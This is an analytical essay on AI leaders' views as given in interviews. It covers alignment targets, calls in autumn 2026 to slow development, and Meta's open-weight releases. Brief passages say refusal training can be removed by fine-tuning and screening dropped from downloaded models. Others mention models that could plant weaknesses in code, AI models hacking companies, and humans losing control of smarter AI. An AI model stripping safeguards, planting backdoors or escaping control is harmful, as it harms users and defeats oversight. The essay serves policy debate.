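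Sutskever proposed aiming for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than making AI care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he suggested that this leads to empathy, including empathy for animals. The argument is speculative, because nobody has shown that an AI system would be sentient, and humans often treat animals badly despite whatever empathy they feel.

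Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, possibly trillions of them, so an AI with this goal might not put humans first. Sutskever conceded that the goal might not be the best criterion. He also said that a very powerful system pursuing even a sensible goal single-mindedly could produce results people would not like. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but he did not know how to do it.

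For the long run, he considered giving everyone a personal AI to earn money and represent them politically, but he feared that people would just read and approve its reports. He suggested instead that people partly merge with AI through brain implants, so that they would understand what it understood. In 2023 he had called becoming part AI "very tempting". By 2025 he said he did not like the solution, though he still thought it was the answer.

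### Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Musk

Hassabis concentrated on testing in his 2024 interview. He wanted much better ways to measure dangerous abilities, including deception, and secure, isolated systems for testing new models. He thought narrower AI tools could help researchers analyze the results. He also thought decisions about superhuman AI should involve governments, academics and civil society across many countries. His approach resembles Sutskever's overlapping checks, with more emphasis on public institutions.

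Zuckerberg told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, that he worried about an untrustworthy government or company gaining much stronger AI than everyone else. He thought this could be as dangerous as letting the technology spread. For the models of the next few years, he prioritized ordinary harms such as fraud and violence over an AI takeover. Meta has long policed such behavior on its social networks, where it uses AI to catch people who also use it, but that experience is less useful when the model itself is the adversary.

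In 2025 Zuckerberg and Patel discussed AI friends and therapists. Zuckerberg said that Americans have fewer friends than they would like and that AI could meet part of the need. Patel worried about products that become too compelling. Zuckerberg preferred to trust people to judge what is valuable in their lives, a principle that suits Meta's business because the company profits from their attention.

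Nadella thinks legal liability slows the adoption of AI, and he also treats it as the main safeguard, so even a very capable AI would act on authority that a human has delegated to it. In his second interview he talked more about trust between countries, arguing that foreign customers' confidence in American companies and institutions could matter more than having the best model. Liability gives companies a strong reason to be careful with the products they sell, but it offers much less protection against a model that causes harm inside a laboratory before release, or against damage too great for any company to pay for.

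Musk was the most fatalistic about human control of AI. He told Patel that humans would eventually account for a tiny share of all intelligence and could not expect to stay in charge of systems far smarter than they are. He would instead give AI values that favor humanity's survival. He hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would find people interesting enough to preserve, and he thinks that forcing a model to say things it believes are false could make it dangerous. He also wants better tools for tracing errors in a model's reasoning, and praised Anthropic's work on them. His argument is weakest in assuming that curiosity leads to protection, since scientists do not always protect what they study.

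Suleyman set out his position elsewhere, in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He proposed very advanced AI that stays within set limits, works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis and always serves people. He rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His timeline is nevertheless among the shortest. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027.

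### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

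This is close to his position in 2023, when he told Patel that Anthropic supported decisions "not to scale as fast as we could", including ones that governments enforce. It differs much more from his position in February 2026, when he was asking mainly for transparency and described removing the obstacles to AI speeding up its own development as one of Anthropic's biggest priorities. Nine months later, he wanted the law to impose a delay at that same point. He had left room for this change in February by saying that governments should act fast once they saw real evidence of danger.

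Hassabis's support for a slowdown fits with the international oversight he favored in 2024. Musk moved further from what he said on the podcast, where he talked about building computing capacity in space as fast as possible, though he had signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a more definite version of Sutskever's idea of a cap. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure misses much of what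 makes a model capable and is easy to game.

These proposals support Sutskever's 2025 prediction to Patel that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would start to work together.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable. Amodei told Patel in February that he expected only three or four companies to dominate AI because entering the market is so expensive, and mandatory testing would add to a newcomer's costs. But the waiting period would most affect the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 is probably Anthropic.

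## Whether the strongest models should be free to download

The outside tests and waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November 2026 depend on a company still being able to control its model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a dangerous version. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model in private. The company can post a safer version later, but it cannot make people install it or make them delete the old one.

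Publishing a model also weakens its safeguards. Programs that screen questions and answers protect only the company's own service, because someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove its knowledge, so anyone with the weights can undo the refusals by fine-tuning, a round of extra training that costs far less than building the model. When Patel raised this in 2024, Zuckerberg agreed. He expected most people to use a model as it came, and some to "try to strip out all the bad stuff".

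### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Zuckerberg argued for open weights mainly because he feared that one untrustworthy group would get far stronger AI than everyone else. He gave Patel an example from computer security. Someone who could travel back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, could break into almost any system. A very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself. Open-source software helps society cope with such holes because many people inspect the code and a fix can spread quickly to banks, hospitals and government offices. He expected widely shared AI to strengthen defenses in the same way.

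Patel asked how this would stop an actual attack. Zuckerberg answered that a weaker AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. That is plausible, but it doesn't support giving everyone the same model, which would leave attacker and defender equally strong. Sharing helps only if defenders outnumber attackers or can fix holes faster than attackers find them.

He found bioweapons a harder case. He said people were right to focus on this danger and that he was not sure everything worked like software security. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training. This is harder to get around than teaching a model to refuse, because the model has less of that knowledge to uncover, but a group with the right texts could try to train it back in.

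Zuckerberg also expected Meta to benefit. The company had published the designs of its servers and data centers through its Open Compute Project. Suppliers standardized on them, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. If outside developers found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, Meta could save billions again. He also resented Apple and Google for blocking features that Meta wanted to offer on phones, and he did not want a few AI companies to have the same power over what Meta could build.

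Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that cost $10 billion to develop if tests showed it was safe. Zuckerberg said it would, "as long as it's helping us". He noted that Meta shares infrastructure but not Instagram's code, and said the decision would be harder if the model became the product.

Zuckerberg set a separate safety condition, that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a bad behavior, and that it was hard to list such behaviors in advance. Patel wanted Meta to write down which findings would stop a release, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk but did not commit to doing it, so Meta remained the only judge of whether a model had met the condition.

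### DeepSeek and the Llama license in 2025

By April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published models that rivaled Llama on text, although it had less computing power than Meta. Zuckerberg told Patel that American export controls were working, because DeepSeek's engineers had to spend their time getting more out of restricted chips. He thought this was why their models, unlike Llama 4, could not handle images or voice. He was more worried about electricity, because China was bringing more power online.

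He also said that open models were on track to overtake closed ones in usage that year. It seemed to Patel that the gap in quality was growing. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Zuckerberg replied that such rankings are easy to game, and that his team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of Maverick that could come near the top. This is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it does not show that the version Meta released was better than its rank suggested.

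Llama's license required applications to carry the words "built with Llama" and companies with more than 700 million users to get Meta's agreement. Zuckerberg said Meta had spent billions of dollars on the models and wanted cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to negotiate before reselling them. He said he would reconsider the license if it drove developers to good alternatives.

Patel asked why Meta should not simply use other companies' open models. Zuckerberg wanted models built to Meta's own needs, and he doubted that other companies would keep publishing theirs if Meta stopped. He cited Android, which started as open software and became steadily more closed.

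He also did not want developers to depend on Chinese models. He said that light fine-tuning does not remove the values built into them, and that a model that writes code could insert weaknesses for a foreign intelligence service to exploit. Meta had seen a harmless example of the first problem when French testers said that an early Llama sounded like an American who had learned French.

### Meta's retreat and partial return

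In 2024 Zuckerberg complained that investors saw open release as temporary and expected Meta to make its models proprietary. He compared them to the Romans who, before the emperor Augustus, understood peace as the time between wars. By 2026, the investors' expectation looked largely right.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published |
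| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Withheld |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, for personal computers | Published |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest | Withheld |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published |

The first public sign came in July 2025, three months after the second interview, when Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta later cited safety concerns when it withheld Muse Spark, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

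In August 2026 he published a 6,500-word essay that used "balance of power" 23 times and "open source" 16 times, by PPC Land's count. He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. Few of his opponents hold that view, since several companies can compete while keeping their weights private. His point that there may be very few such companies is stronger.

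Two months later, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta acknowledged that the model is weaker than Muse Wonder, which came out the same week. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance.

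The safety explanation fits the condition Zuckerberg set in 2024, but commercial reasons probably mattered more. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes a new research group at Meta that prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Zuckerberg had said release would be harder to justify in this situation, because the model is the product.

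The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Meta published an updated version of Muse Spark six months after withholding the original. By then, Chinese developers were already giving away models of similar quality, so Meta had little advantage left to lose. Safety could also explain the delay, since one more model adds less danger when others like it are already public. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know which dangerous abilities Muse Wonder has that Muse Spark Open lacks.

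Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). If Meta publishes those criteria, it will have done much of what Patel asked for in 2024.

Critics objected to the essay for different reasons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared AI could help protect voting and benefits systems from hackers, but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked how anyone could control something far smarter. His objection applies to closed models too,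 and he wants governments to help pause advanced AI altogether.

### Bad actors and stolen weights

Hassabis had raised the central objection in February 2024, seven weeks before Zuckerberg's first interview. He told Patel that DeepMind strongly supports open science and has published systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he wanted supporters of open general-purpose models to explain how they would stop bad actors, from individuals to rogue states, from using them to do harm, and he had not heard a clear and compelling answer. Zuckerberg's argument about shared defenses is a partial answer for software but a poor one for biology, where nobody can send out a fix overnight.

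Sutskever told Patel that he could imagine foreign governments trying the open models of 2023 for propaganda. He thought large-scale misuse could be tracked, but tracking is much harder when the model runs on computers the developer doesn't control.

Keeping weights private helps only if a company can protect them. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic could stop a determined state from taking the weights of Claude 2. Amodei said "They would succeed" if this were the state's top priority. He wanted an attack to cost more than training a comparable model, so that a thief would have little reason to try. He admitted that Anthropic had not reached that level of security. The company required two keys for access to the weights and told employees only the technical secrets they needed. Amodei was sure that a firm of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy.

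Amodei's security target becomes harder to meet as models become more expensive. He accepted at the time that a leading model cost roughly $100 million to train. A $1 billion attack would make no sense against such a model, but it would be a bargain against the $10 billion model that Patel described to Zuckerberg a year later. Hassabis was more confident in his company's security, because DeepMind adds its own protections to Google's. He still expected to want air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks, within three to five years.

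The risk of theft weakens the case for closed models but does not defeat it. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas publishing them also gives them to small groups that could never steal them. This difference matters most for biological weapons, where much of the worry is about people who lack a state's expertise.

A model's abilities can also spread without anyone taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that this could preserve 90% or 95% of a model's intelligence at a tenth of its size. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using the method, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do so. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which suits a company trying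 to catch up with closed rivals.

### How far behind the open models are

Nadella sees open models mainly as a limit on monopoly. In February 2025 he told Patel that corporate customers insist on several suppliers, and that closed operating systems such as Windows always end up with an open-source counterpart. He expected the same for AI. In November he told Patel that a company that makes models could suffer a "winner's curse", because its expensive work is "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. Microsoft would do well in that market, since it rents out computers that can run any model.

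Dylan Patel, the co-host, cited figures that suggested otherwise. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025, even though there were more Chinese open models than ever. Nadella allowed for one exception to his view, a model so far ahead of the others that it could take the whole market.

In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed ones by some months. Meta's Muse Spark Open is in roughly the same tier as the leading Chinese models, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, also an open-weight model.

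These releases partly support Nadella's view. TechCentral.ie reported that cheap Chinese models have pushed American companies to lower their prices. Customers with routine work can therefore bargain, but those with the hardest tasks still have to pay for a closed model.

Zuckerberg's predictions were less accurate. Other developers kept publishing after Meta withheld Muse Spark, so open development did not depend on Meta's example, though he had feared it would. The weakness he saw in DeepSeek did not hold Chinese developers back for long, and they have since led in open models that handle images and sound. Open models have not become the most used among the public, since ChatGPT and Gemini both run on closed ones.

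The evidence is less clear on concentration of power. A lag of some months between closed and open models may be harmless while progress is steady, but if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the same lag could mean a large difference in ability. Open models would then be least able to limit concentrated power when Zuckerberg most wants them to.

Lower prices and more suppliers do not resolve Hassabis's question. The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some warning, because a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a closed model, where its developer can study it. A few months may be enough to fix many software holes, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. Because the leading open models come from China, an American company that withholds its weights can delay but not prevent the spread of a dangerous ability.
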